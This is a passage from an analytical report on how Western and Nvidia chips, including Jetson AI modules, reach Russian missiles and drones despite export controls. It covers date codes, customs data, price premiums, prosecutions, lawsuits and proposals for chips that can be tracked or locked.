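The time between a chip's date code and the weapon's recovery also sets an upper limit on how long the chip took to reach Russia. That time includes several sales, shipping, assembly and the weapon's delivery to a launch site.

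| Weapon | Part | Date on the part | Weapon recovered | Longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed 136 | Voltage converter from a Chinese company | 9–15 January 2023 | 22 April 2023 | 15 weeks |
| S-71M cruise missile | Nvidia Jetson Orin module | March 2025 | By 12 August 2026 | 17 months |
| Geran-4 drone | STMicroelectronics microcontroller | Early February 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 6 months |
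| Geran-4 drone | Vishay power diode | Mid-February 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 6 months |
| Geran-4 drone | CTS timing chip | March 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 5 months |

The shortest gap is weak evidence about Western controls because it involves a Chinese part in an Iranian-made drone, and the part's maker may have sold it legally. The American and European parts in the other rows are better evidence because those brands' home countries had banned such exports to Russia years earlier.

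Production dates can also show that a weapon has come to rely less on imports. CAR found nearly 800 intact components in a Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered near Kyiv in August 2024. Markings showed that Russia had built the missile between April and June that year. CAR sorted 466 of the components by year of production. Russian companies had made 29% of the parts from 2021, but 90% of those from 2023 and 94% of those from 2024.

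This shift toward Russian parts is one of the better signs that export controls had an effect, although some of it might have appeared without them. A Russian factory can deliver a new chip to a missile plant within weeks, while an imported chip may spend a year with distributors, so the newest parts in any Russian missile will tend to be Russian. But delay alone probably can't explain such a large change. Russia makes far fewer cruise missiles than drones and seems to have been able to supply many of the missiles' simpler parts itself.

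### The Jetson in the S-71M missile

On 12 August 2026 Defence Intelligence of Ukraine announced that its specialists had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in an S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian air-launched cruise missile. The announcement, *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026), says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* reports that the War & Sanctions entry dates the module to March 2025.

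The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *俄巡航导弹惊现AI芯片！英伟达回应* (2026), relaying a Tom's Hardware report, adds that the module looks like a Jetson Orin NX and that the chip's markings also point to March 2025. The missile reportedly flies up to 300 kilometres with a 250-kilogram warhead. The module could recognise objects in the missile's camera images and help steer the missile towards its target, but the Ukrainian agency has not confirmed that it does. A German shop sells the same module for €685.

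Russia must have obtained the module after the bans, even if the date code is wrong. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* points out that Nvidia closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales in 2022, a year before it released this model.

Nvidia replied that it sells Jetsons to students, developers and start-ups, does not sell them in Russia and cannot track them after a sale. It added that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels". A module from March 2025 could have been bought used, but it had at most 17 months to be used, resold, taken to Russia, fired in a missile and examined. New stock sold through a reseller fits those dates better. Either route would be a failure of the destination-based controls, which cover both new and used goods.

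*Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026, *Tom's Hardware*) states in its summary that AI accelerators are under export control but "hardware that can run AI models locally is not". This is broadly right about performance-based rules but misleading about Russia, because sending a Jetson there requires a licence.

### The 2026 chips in a Geran-4

In 2026, Russia began to mass-produce the Geran-4, a faster jet-powered drone. Ukrainian forces shot one down over the Kyiv region on 12 August. Three months later, *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) described its contents, based on a Ukrainian intelligence report that the *Kyiv Independent* had seen.

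The drone contained nearly 100 foreign components, and 12 had readable dates. Seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. The newest were timing chips, which synchronize a circuit's parts. They had date codes from January to March 2026 and markings consistent with those of the American company CTS. A diode had the brand of Vishay, another American company, and a microcontroller had the brand of the Swiss-based STMicroelectronics. The microcontroller's markings showed that a plant in Malaysia had assembled and tested it.

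None of the 12 dated parts came from a pre-war stockpile. The other 80 or more might have, but Russia could evidently still get at least some new Western parts four years after the bans. In early July Vlasiuk had predicted that parts from 2026 would turn up within weeks, and this drone came down less than six weeks later.

Nobody outside Ukraine has authenticated the chips. The *Kyiv Independent* and its partners sent photographs to the three companies. STMicroelectronics and Vishay described their compliance policies without discussing the parts, and CTS did not reply. The chips may be counterfeit, since CAR has confirmed with manufacturers that some components in its own collection are fakes. A dealer who relabels old chips also has a reason to print a recent date on them.

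The seven newest dates are probably not all false. They appear on different kinds of parts bearing the brands of several companies, and most of these parts are too cheap to be worth much effort to fake. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), a journalist's account of examinations of a Geran-4 and a Geran-5, adds some support by mentioning components from late 2025 and early 2026. However, its Geran-4 also came down in August and is probably the same drone, so this may not be independent confirmation.

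### Ordinary parts and AI processors

Most of the recovered components perform routine functions. CAR's list includes amplifiers, antennas, satellite-navigation modules, motion sensors, microprocessors and voltage regulators. The Kh-69 had 71 voltage converters, which supply each circuit with the voltage it needs. It also had 39 power-switching transistors in its onboard computer and thermal camera, 30 of them Russian. DroneXL reports that each Geran drone carries 8 to 12 transistors from the German company Infineon, sold on eBay for $29.90.

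RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022) notes that many of the same chips are in household goods such as microwaves. In May 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told senators that Russian forces were stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for parts. CAR has found no evidence that directly supports this claim, and Russia can buy the chips separately.

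Ordinary parts can improve even a drone's autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence found an American-made sensor in a Geran-4, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine finds US-made navigation sensor inside Russia's new jet-powered drone*. It corrects the drift of the drone's gyroscopes, so the drone can hold its course more accurately without outside signals. The sensor runs no neural network and has no meaningful TPP.

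AI processors are rare in records of parts recovered from weapons. Jackson, a lawyer, searched the War & Sanctions database in November 2026 and found that nine of 6,377 records (0.14%) were for Nvidia parts. The parts came from weapons including the Lancet, the V2U, a modified Shahed and the S-71M.

This percentage understates the importance of AI hardware. A weapon needs one main AI processor but dozens of regulators, transistors and timing chips. If all 214 weapon entries had one Nvidia record each, Nvidia would still account for only 3.4% of the total. Comparing the nine records with the 214 entries is more informative and gives about 4% at most. That figure is still a poor guide to how many AI-equipped weapons Russia has used, because an entry for a rare missile counts the same as one for a drone that Russia launches by the thousand. A search for Nvidia also misses AI hardware from other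 makers.

Lowering the US performance limit to cover every Jetson would therefore affect almost none of the parts in these collections. It could make onboard target selection harder if Russia had no other suitable board. But ordinary Gerans need no AI processor, so most of Russia's long-range drone attacks could continue unchanged.

Existing lists cover most of the parts that investigators find. When CAR compared parts from Shaheds, a Kh-69 and North Korean missiles with the Common High Priority List, less than 10% fell outside it. More than a quarter of the Shahed parts and about 40% of the Kh-69 parts belonged to Tier 1, the most critical group. Coverage is high because governments built the list around parts they had already seen in Russian weapons. With most of the recovered parts already listed, adding more customs codes would achieve little. The main weakness is in how governments and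 companies apply the rules.

Hayes also says that companies outside the participating countries make many or even most of the simpler items on the list, a weakness that better enforcement would not fix. Manufacturers often told CAR that no export controls covered their parts when they sold them.

### The shift to Chinese parts

Russia has replaced many Western parts with Chinese ones. By May 2026, Chinese components made up 65% of the foreign electronics that examiners had identified in the Geran-2, the mass-produced Russian version of the Shahed. In a statement published by the Ukrainian president's office, Vlasiuk called this "forced shift" a sign that sanctions work. He also acknowledged that Russia was launching more missiles and drones than a year earlier.

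Both statements can be true, but the second matters more to the people under attack. Changing suppliers takes Russia engineering time and may reduce quality. But once engineers have redesigned a board around Chinese parts, Russia no longer needs the smuggling routes that made Western parts slow and expensive to obtain. Sanctions that force this change may therefore become less effective.

Most foreign components in the newest drones still come from American companies. By Shumlianskyi's count, American companies made 76 of the 98 foreign components in the Geran-4 and 81 of the 115 in the Geran-5, while Chinese companies made 10 and 11, respectively. One possible reason is that designers start with the parts they know best and look for substitutes once production is running. If so, export controls would do the most damage in a new weapon's first year or two.

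Counting chips by brand also understates China's part in these drones. Chinese companies put Western chips on the flight computers for both models, which they build to order for Alabuga, the Russian factory that assembles the drones. An American chip maker or its distributor might therefore see only an order from a Chinese electronics company. The V2U's Jetson also came on a Chinese board.

The trend in missiles is different. UNITED24 Media reports that an Iskander ballistic missile from 2025 had fewer American and European parts, and more Russian and Belarusian ones, than one from 2022. It says the locally made chips were of poor quality "so far", but that this had not visibly affected the missile's performance.

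Tracing has had at least one clear success. According to Vlasiuk, parts from a Dutch company disappeared from Shaheds after Ukraine worked with manufacturers and law enforcement in partner countries. He did not name the company or say what replaced its parts. Russia kept producing the drones, so it presumably found a substitute or managed without the parts.

### Arrival and ease of supply

A chip found in wreckage proves that Russia obtained it, but not how much Russia paid, how many orders failed or how long engineers spent on substitutes. *Russian import of critical components* (2023), an early Kyiv School of Economics study that drew on 58 captured pieces of equipment, found that Russia was relying partly on large stocks and partly on evasion and weak enforcement. It also found that some replacements cost more or were of lower quality, and that a lack of certain advanced parts had become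 a major constraint.

The Geran-4's date codes suggest that the stocks now matter less and that the supply routes are fairly fast. The newest timing chips went from the factory to a downed drone in about five months. Many legitimate manufacturers keep chips in a warehouse for longer than that. But the codes come from one drone, and cheap parts sold by thousands of dealers are the easiest to obtain. A rarer part may take much longer.

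These collections include only weapons that Russia finished. If a chip shortage stopped a factory from building a thousand drones, those drones would never appear in a teardown, so the collections would look much the same whether controls had cut production by half or not at all. Examiners could learn more by following one model through successive batches and recording when a part disappears, what replaces it and whether the weapon gets worse. CAR's comparison of parts by year in the Kh-69 comes closest to this, but it covers a single missile.

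## What customs records, prices and court cases show about evasion

Traders have to declare what they ship, so customs records contain some information that wreckage cannot provide, such as who sold a part and for how much. Court files add to this because prosecutors have to explain how they think a scheme worked.

### Nvidia products in customs records

On 5 December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle published an investigation into how Nvidia's products reach Russia. Its journalists found sales of at least $108 million in customs records going back to the start of the full-scale invasion in February 2022, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). More than 300 companies from countries including China, Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Finland had sold to Russian buyers. Most made only one shipment. Some of the buyers supply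 the Russian arms industry directly.

The sum covers all of Nvidia's products, including graphics cards for games and workstations, so Jetsons probably make up only part of it. Most of the goods were already under US or EU restrictions when they shipped, but some weren't, so not every sale breached sanctions.

The $108 million averages at most $360,000 for each of the 300 sellers. Nearly 80 of them have appeared on US or EU sanctions lists, and more than 200 have not. UNN's *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* (2026) reports that the listed sellers were added after they had supplied the goods. Listing a company at that point may disrupt its other business and frighten its bank, but it does little to stop Nvidia products if the company was never going to ship more.

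Some of the trade involved companies inside the EU. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* reports that a Finnish company supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg firm under EU sanctions. The Finnish company's chief executive is charged with violating sanctions. The documents list a second Finnish company as the logistics agent for a shipment of Nvidia computer equipment from Turkey to Mayak. According to Petryszyn's *Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji* (2026), both businessmen deny breaking the rules, and the second says that his goods were not restricted and went through customs lawfully.

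### Trade volumes and rerouting

Nvidia's products are a small part of Russia's electronics imports. Russia imported more than $1.7 billion of US and European chips in 2023, according to customs records reviewed by Bloomberg and cited by TechSpot. Yle's total for Nvidia products, spread evenly over nearly five years, is about $22 million a year, or little more than 1% of the 2023 figure.

In September 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that Russia's imports of materials for military production totalled $8.8 billion between January and October 2023, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, had published much the same figure in January 2024 for "battlefield goods", the kinds of product that investigators find in Russian weapons. It put the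 total only about 10% below the level before sanctions.

Much of this trade went through third countries instead. In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, economists linked to the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, compared Western exports to Russia with exports to its neighbours. Direct exports to Russia fell sharply after the invasion, while exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose.

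Trade statistics don't show whether chips were resold, so the economists had to infer it. Western exports of sanctioned goods to those three countries rose more than exports of other goods. This is hard to explain without resale to Russia, even if the countries were also buying from the West what they used to buy from Russia. The extra trade was still small compared with the fall in direct exports to Russia.

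China is a much bigger supplier, and since 2023 it has prohibited the transfer of drones and dual-use components to Russia or Ukraine for military purposes. Nordsint (2026), in a joint investigation with The Insider, posed as a prospective Russian client and told Chinese manufacturers that the parts were for military use. It found a network of companies willing to sell anyway.

These Chinese sellers knew, or thought they knew, who would end up with their products, whereas Western chip makers usually say diversion happens because they don't know. Better tracking would not have changed the Chinese sellers' decision unless someone was also prepared to punish them.

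### The price premium

If sanctions make a part harder to get, Russia should have to pay more for it. Researchers usually estimate the extra cost by dividing a shipment's declared value by the number of items in it, then comparing Russia's average price with other countries'.

In 2025, BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, compared the prices of export-controlled goods that China sells to Russia with those of similar Chinese goods sold to other countries. Between 2021 and 2024, the average price rose by about 87% for Russia and about 9% for the other countries. Some of the difference may come from Russia buying better models rather than paying a premium, but the difference is large and covers many kinds of product.

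Higher prices also change what the trade totals mean, because the totals are in dollars. Russia's spending in 2023 was about 90% of its earlier level. If the price of all battlefield goods had risen by 87% by then, Russia would have received 0.9 ÷ 1.87, or about 48%, of the earlier quantity. This is an extreme case, because BOFIT's 87% figure runs to 2024 and applies only to China. Still, a 10% fall in value could easily reflect a much larger fall in the number of parts.

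For a small AI processor, even a steep markup may not matter much. Suppose Russia wants 10,000 modules with a list price of $250 and has to pay three times as much:

10,000 × $250 × 3 = $7.5 million

That is about 7% of Yle's total. The table below shows the cost at different list prices and markups, and each cost as a share of the $108 million. The middle list price is close to that of the cheapest current Jetson kit, and the highest is roughly what a German shop charges for the more powerful Orin NX.

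| List price | No markup | Threefold markup | Tenfold markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $2.5 million (2%) | $7.5 million (7%) | $25 million (23%) |
| $400 | $4 million (4%) | $12 million (11%) | $40 million (37%) |
| $800 | $8 million (7%) | $24 million (22%) | $80 million (74%) |

The 10,000 modules are an assumption. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,600 Molniya-2 and Lancet drones in September 2025. At that rate, 10,000 modules would last about four months. If customs officers seized half of all shipments and Russia had to pay for those too, the 10,000 modules in the basic example would cost $15 million. If only 1% of Yle's total had been spent on modules at $750 each, Russia would have about 1,440.

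A markup on the module matters more for a cheap weapon than for an expensive one. A Lancet costs around $50,000, so a module with a list price of $250 would add only about 5% even at a tenfold markup. The first Molniya reportedly cost about $300. Adding the module would raise that to $550 at list price, $1,050 at a threefold markup, and $2,800 at a tenfold markup.

Counting only hardware, the processor module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by at least the same percentage as it raises the drone's cost. A drone that hits 15% of the time would have to reach about 28% with the module at list price and 53% at triple the price. Soldiers and manufacturers say that last-leg guidance brings small attack drones to 70–80%, so the module could be worth buying even at triple the price. At ten times the list price it could not pay for itself, because the required hit rate would be an impossible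 140%.

A high enough markup could therefore keep Jetsons out of the cheapest drones. The drone makers would probably use a weaker chip instead, like the ones in the $50 to $100 guidance modules sold in Ukraine. No plausible markup would make much difference for cruise missiles and expensive drones.

### What customs data miss

Customs records can make export controls look more effective than they are. TechSpot reports that Russian customs figures showed imports of Intel processors falling by 95% in 2024. Yet the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than the year before. One industry executive hinted that the figures differed because the paperwork often left out the word "processor".

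Yle's count also evidently leaves out at least some Nvidia chips that entered Russia inside other companies' computers, so its total is a minimum. TechSpot reports that an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months, 998 of them with Nvidia's H100 accelerators. The servers were worth about $300 million, nearly three times Yle's total for all Nvidia products over almost five years. At roughly $270,000 a server, the H100s must have accounted for much of the price.

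Goods that reach Russia from Kazakhstan, Armenia, Kyrgyzstan or Belarus usually don't cross a customs border, because all five countries belong to the Eurasian Economic Union. A customs declaration also describes only one crossing, so it can't show whether the importer later resold a module to a university or a missile factory. Bloomberg's records for 2023 did not identify who had sold the chips to Russia or when the chips were made.

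Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so journalists and economists now depend heavily on records from private data sellers. For an earlier investigation of Finnish exporters, Yle used customs data from an unidentified foreign commercial operator, along with police files and court documents (The Moscow Times, 2024). Police and court documents can link a shipment to its use. Here they included letters in which border guards from Russia's security service, the FSB, thanked a shipbuilding company for its timely "delivery of goods under EU sanctions".

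Most of these gaps make the totals too low. But customs records also include Nvidia hardware bought by Russian hospitals, banks and gamers, which inflates the totals as a measure of what goes into weapons.

### Prosecutions and fines

Most public cases follow the same general pattern. An exporter sells to a company in a third country, the paperwork lists that company or one of its customers as the final user, and the goods go on to a country that could not have bought them directly. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles export cases, told Gerut that Turkey and the United Arab Emirates are typical stops.

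In 2023, Finnish authorities began investigating two companies, reportedly run by the same person, over at least 30 shipments to Russia. The shipments included about 3,500 drones worth over €2 million, and over €600,000 of microcontrollers and other semiconductor parts, according to Meduza's *Finnish authorities launch investigation into companies suspected of supplying drones to Russia* (2023). Finnish Customs recorded 58 cases of all kinds between the start of 2025 and March 2026, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2026). In one case, an exporter declared that 135 trucks were going through Russia to Kazakhstan and Turkey, but they allegedly never left Russia.

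If customs officers struggle to make sure that 135 trucks that enter Russia drive out again, they are unlikely to do better with a parcel of circuit boards.

American penalties fall much more heavily on trade with China than on trade with Russia. Gerut reports that BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China in the year to May 2026. According to YAC News, the Commerce Department fined six companies a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia between January 2025 and late November 2026. The monthly averages are about $35 million for China and $250,000 for Russia.

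The comparison is rough because a single penalty of $252 million accounts for most of the China figure. BIS imposed it on Applied Materials, which had illegally shipped $126 million of chip-making equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Even without that case, the monthly rate for China is more than 50 times higher than for Russia. One reason is that penalties tend to grow with the value of the goods, and the parts Russia needs are cheap. Another is that anything connected to China is the top priority for enforcement, according to Rybicki.

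A low total can mean that few companies broke the rules, that investigators caught few of those that did, or that the cases are still in progress. The recovered parts make it unlikely that few companies broke the rules. Complex investigations usually take years, so some cases of diversion from 2025 and 2026 may not reach court until near the end of the decade. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal year 2027, which would double the export control workforce.

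### Smuggled data-centre chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He was referring to advanced AI chips going to China, and maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the statement as his first acknowledgement of such smuggling. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

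Huang's testimony is useful mainly because he had a strong interest in denying the problem and had denied it for years. It provides little detail. By UNN's count, he told Congress 138 times that he did not remember something about chip supplies to China, and 122 times that he did not know.

In a case that US prosecutors brought in March 2026, three people allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for export to China, while pretending that the buyers were in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped that order and a later one for 500 servers (Gerut). In a Florida case, prosecutors said that 400 A100 chips reached China through a sham property company, but that officers stopped two other attempts, involving ten supercomputers and 50 newer H200 chips. The largest case concerns an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Supermicro's servers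 to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. The defendant, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

In principle, servers should be much easier to trace than small modules. The 750 servers would have cost about $227,000 each, about as much as 900 modules at $250 each. A server with eight data-centre chips weighs around 100 kilograms, and running 750 of them takes several megawatts of electricity. A seller who receives such an order has good reason to ask where the servers will go and can visit the building. The main buyers are also few enough for a manufacturer to know most of them.

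An Orin NX module is about seven centimetres long, and 10,000 of them would fit on a few pallets. An order for twenty looks like one from a start-up or a university course.

Nvidia's spokesperson told Gerut that diverting servers is "a recipe for failure" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. The lack of support may deter someone running thousands of linked chips, which break down and need expert maintenance. It matters very little for a module in a drone that will fly once. A weapons designer tests one board on a bench, copies the software onto the rest and no longer needs Nvidia.

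Servers still get through, because being able to trace them only helps if the country where they stop is willing to hold them. The Indian company's shipments were large, expensive and visible in trade records, but they were legal under Indian trade rules. The United States claims authority over the re-export of its advanced chips from anywhere in the world, but it can't make Indian customs officers enforce that.

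Servers are also more profitable to smuggle than modules, and one server might earn a smuggler more than hundreds of modules would. Greg Thomas, whose company ChainSentry monitors grey-market chip sales, told Gerut that export controls had made advanced chips artificially scarce and that "the money is just too good". So servers attract the most determined smugglers even though they are the easiest to trace, and the number of court cases doesn't show whether servers or modules get through more often.

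Some evidence suggests that fear of prosecution can interrupt the server trade. RBC-Ukraine relays an investigation by the technology channel Gamers Nexus, which found that shell companies had been sending H100s and H200s to Russia through China. When the scandal over Huang's personal conduct became public in November 2026, Chinese intermediaries reportedly ran short of stock and tried to order from an independent American company, which refused because it feared criminal prosecution. Controls are meant to deter sales in this way, though this is one outlet's account of a few days.

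Frontier AI developers and arms makers differ most in how many chips they need. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of data-centre chips working together, so catching half of a smuggler's servers may leave the developer with too few. An arms maker that loses half its modules can order twice as many for a few million dollars more.

### What suppliers owe

Nvidia says it does not sell Jetsons in Russia and cannot track them after a sale. In July 2025 it told TechSpot that it would stop supplying any Jetson distributor it found breaking US export rules. It did not answer Yle's questions about how it keeps its products from reaching Russia.

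The promise depends on the word "discover". UNN slightly overstates US law when it writes that Nvidia is obliged to check the end users of its products. Under BIS's guidance, exporters should look out for "red flags", such as a buyer whose business has no use for the product. If there are any, the exporter has to ask further questions; otherwise it can generally accept what the customer tells it. A distributor that sells boards to thousands of small customers will find red flags in some of its orders, but only if someone checks for them.

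Critics argue that chip makers could look much harder for diverted chips, for example by requiring distributors to report unusual orders, and could refuse to renew contracts with distributors whose parts keep turning up in wreckage. The Senate subcommittee that examined four American chip makers wanted regular audits of distributors. Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods have had to include a ban on resale to Russia in many of their contracts with foreign buyers. The ban gives an exporter grounds to sue or drop a customer who breaks it, but only after the exporter finds out about the resale.

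These measures would probably work better against regular diverters than against the sellers in Yle's records, because most of those sellers appeared only once. They would not affect used boards. A manufacturer can reasonably ask how much it should spend to control a $250 product, and a tracking device in the chip would raise other questions.

Ukrainians have gone to federal court in Texas to try to settle the question of duty, suing Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics over five people who were injured or killed in Russian attacks. One complaint, over the strike on a children's hospital, accuses the companies of "willful ignorance" and of failures in distributor screening, according to The Texas Lawbook.

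*Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) reports a hearing in May. Robert Julian, for the Ukrainians, said export law already required the companies to "know your customers and determine if there are any red flags", so a jury could decide whether they had taken ordinary care. Tom Melsheimer, for Texas Instruments, replied that its products were lawful and that it did not know how they had reached Russian weapons. He also argued that the plaintiffs could not show that the weapons that hurt them contained these four companies' chips, because Russian weapons used chips from many manufacturers. Intel's lawyer added that federal export rules precluded a state negligence claim.

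Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. According to Curriden's *Judge* (2026), Fitzwater rejected Intel's argument about federal law but found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' conduct caused the injuries. They needed facts suggesting that that conduct was a substantial factor in the attack and that the harm would not have happened without it.

That test is very hard to meet when the parts are interchangeable. Even if investigators matched a chip in the wreckage to a careless sale, the company could argue that Russia would have bought a similar chip from someone else. Having many alternative suppliers weakens export controls and also protects each supplier from liability. A plaintiff would have a better chance if the component were rare and had a serial number, and if the distributor had ignored a specific warning. The ruling on federal law at least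 leaves room for such a case.

In a newer suit, filed in Manhattan in August 2026, Ukrainian civilians and bereaved families allege that long-range wireless equipment from the American networking company Ubiquiti was a key part of Russia's drone campaign (TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*). The equipment is a finished product with a recognisable role, so it may be easier to connect to an attack than a voltage converter, but the plaintiffs would still have to show what Ubiquiti knew.

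### Failure, or a higher price

Some people conclude from the recovered chips and trade figures that the controls on Russia have failed. Others say that no embargo on ordinary goods could be complete, and that the controls have worked by making Russia pay more and wait longer. Congress acknowledged in its 2018 export control law that controls one country imposes alone on widely available items "generally are less effective".

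The argument about cost holds for Russia's import bill. If all $8.8 billion of Russia's military imports in 2023 had carried the premium that BOFIT found on Chinese goods, about $3.7 billion of that would have been extra cost, which Russia could not spend on more weapons. The premium on other countries' goods may have been lower, and even $3.7 billion is only about 3% of Russia's military spending that year, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at $109 billion.

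The evidence of delay is mixed. The newest chips in the Geran-4 arrived within months, but the S-71M's module may have taken more than a year. Customs data do not show how much delay slows the design of a new weapon.

The case that export controls fail is stronger for onboard AI. Controls that raise costs work best when the goods are expensive or the buyer needs a great many of them, but a small AI processor is cheap and each weapon needs only one. Russia's cheapest drones are the exception, because a large enough markup on the processor could double or triple the price of the drone. The controls would have to be strict enough to cause that markup and sustain it as Chinese boards improve.

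Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by recording the prices Russian electronics dealers advertise online for Jetsons and similar boards each week, and comparing them with prices in Germany or Japan. If the difference grew after a prosecution or a new sanctions list, the measure would have had some effect. If it stayed at 20 or 30%, that would mean Russian arms makers can buy these processors almost as easily as anyone else.

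## Whether small processors could be tracked or locked

Governments could ask manufacturers to build processors that reveal their location or stop working for unauthorized users, rather than try to police every resale. Ansari lists 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI: seven for monitoring, six for verifying what an operator has declared, and seven for enforcement. Ansari rates each one as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative.

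The deployable mechanisms include billing records, electricity monitoring and site inspections, all of which require a data centre. Location checks, licences that expire unless renewed, and on-chip metering act on the chip itself, so they could in principle still work after a module is sold. Engineers designed all three for data-centre chips.

### Location checks

A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

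Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. NVIDIA already has a similar system. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November the company began requiring "neoclouds" (newer firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring software. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and estimates their location partly from signal delay. NVIDIA says a small program on each server sends readings to a cloud service.

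The cost would not prevent a similar scheme for small modules, since $1 million spread over a million of them is a dollar each. The difficulty is that small modules are often offline. A quick reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply or none proves very little, because the network may be congested or the device switched off. Data-centre chips run almost constantly, so an inspector has reason to ask about one that stops replying. A drone's module may spend months in a box, a few hours on a workbench and 20 minutes in the air. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas. Many lawful devices, such as farm robots and underwater cameras, are also offline for long periods, so a lack of reply wouldn't distinguish them from weapons.

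### Licences that expire

Under a licence system, a chip slows down or stops by default unless it has a valid licence. Ansari describes a design by the engineer James Petrie in which the chip generates a random number and an authority signs it. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits and, if the signature is valid, allows a further set amount of computation. Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each make this check. On an H100, 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of the chip.

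A licence suits an offline device better than a location check does, since the owner has to contact the authority only to renew it and could carry the new licence to the device on a memory stick. But Petrie's version suits a weapon poorly, because its allowance runs down only as the chip computes. A module in storage uses none of it and would still work on the day of the attack. A licence with an expiry date would avoid this, but the module would then need a clock that keeps time without power and that its owner can't reset.

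The length of the licence is also a problem. The newest chips in the Geran-4 went from the factory to a downed drone in at most five months. A front company in Hong Kong could obtain a six-month licence before shipping the module, and the licence would still be valid when the drone flew. A one-month licence would hinder smugglers more, but it would also burden farmers whose robots have no internet connection.

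A RAND scheme, also in Ansari's survey, would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. That would make an H100 useless for training a large model. The small Jetson would still run at 0.33 TOPS, which on paper is twice what the YOLO26n detector needs to process 30 frames a second. Real chips are less efficient than their ratings suggest, but a lock for small processors would probably still have to stop them completely.

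Stopping a processor completely can be dangerous when it is steering a delivery drone or a car. Whoever issues the licences could also disable many civilian machines, by mistake or on purpose, and so could anyone who stole the signing key. Ukrainian manufacturers use similar boards, so a political dispute over licences could ground Ukraine's drones, even though the controls on Russia are meant to help Ukraine. Ansari rates remote disabling as needing technical research and as politically speculative, because many states would refuse to give another country such power over their computers.

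### Metering

On-chip metering counts a chip's operations so that a regulator can check a developer's reported training compute or halt a run at a set limit. The H100 already has counters of this kind, but its engineers built them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Stronger designs spread the counting across many small blocks or put it in a separate guard processor inside a tamper-proof case. Ansari rates metering as requiring research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years until enough chips have it.

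Even a perfect meter would be little use against a drone. In a 20-minute flight at full speed, the small Jetson performs:

(33 × 10^12) × 1,200 ≈ 4 × 10^16 operations

A warehouse robot running the same board 24 hours a day performs 72 times as many operations daily as one attack requires. Any allowance large enough for the robot's daily work would therefore cover dozens of attacks. The meter also records only the amount of arithmetic, so it can't distinguish a chip processing pictures of parcels from one processing pictures of trucks.

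### Tampering and old stock

Owners can attack a lock on hardware they hold. According to Ansari, commercial firms mostly look for software flaws, while well-funded private groups can also extract a chip's secrets by measuring its power use or disrupt it with voltage spikes, and states can open a chip and edit its circuits. Ansari proposes that protection need only make cheating cost more than complying for firms and private groups, and leave traces that inspectors can find when a state cheats.

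The second half of that standard fails for weapons. Nobody inspects a Russian drone factory, and the evidence explodes.

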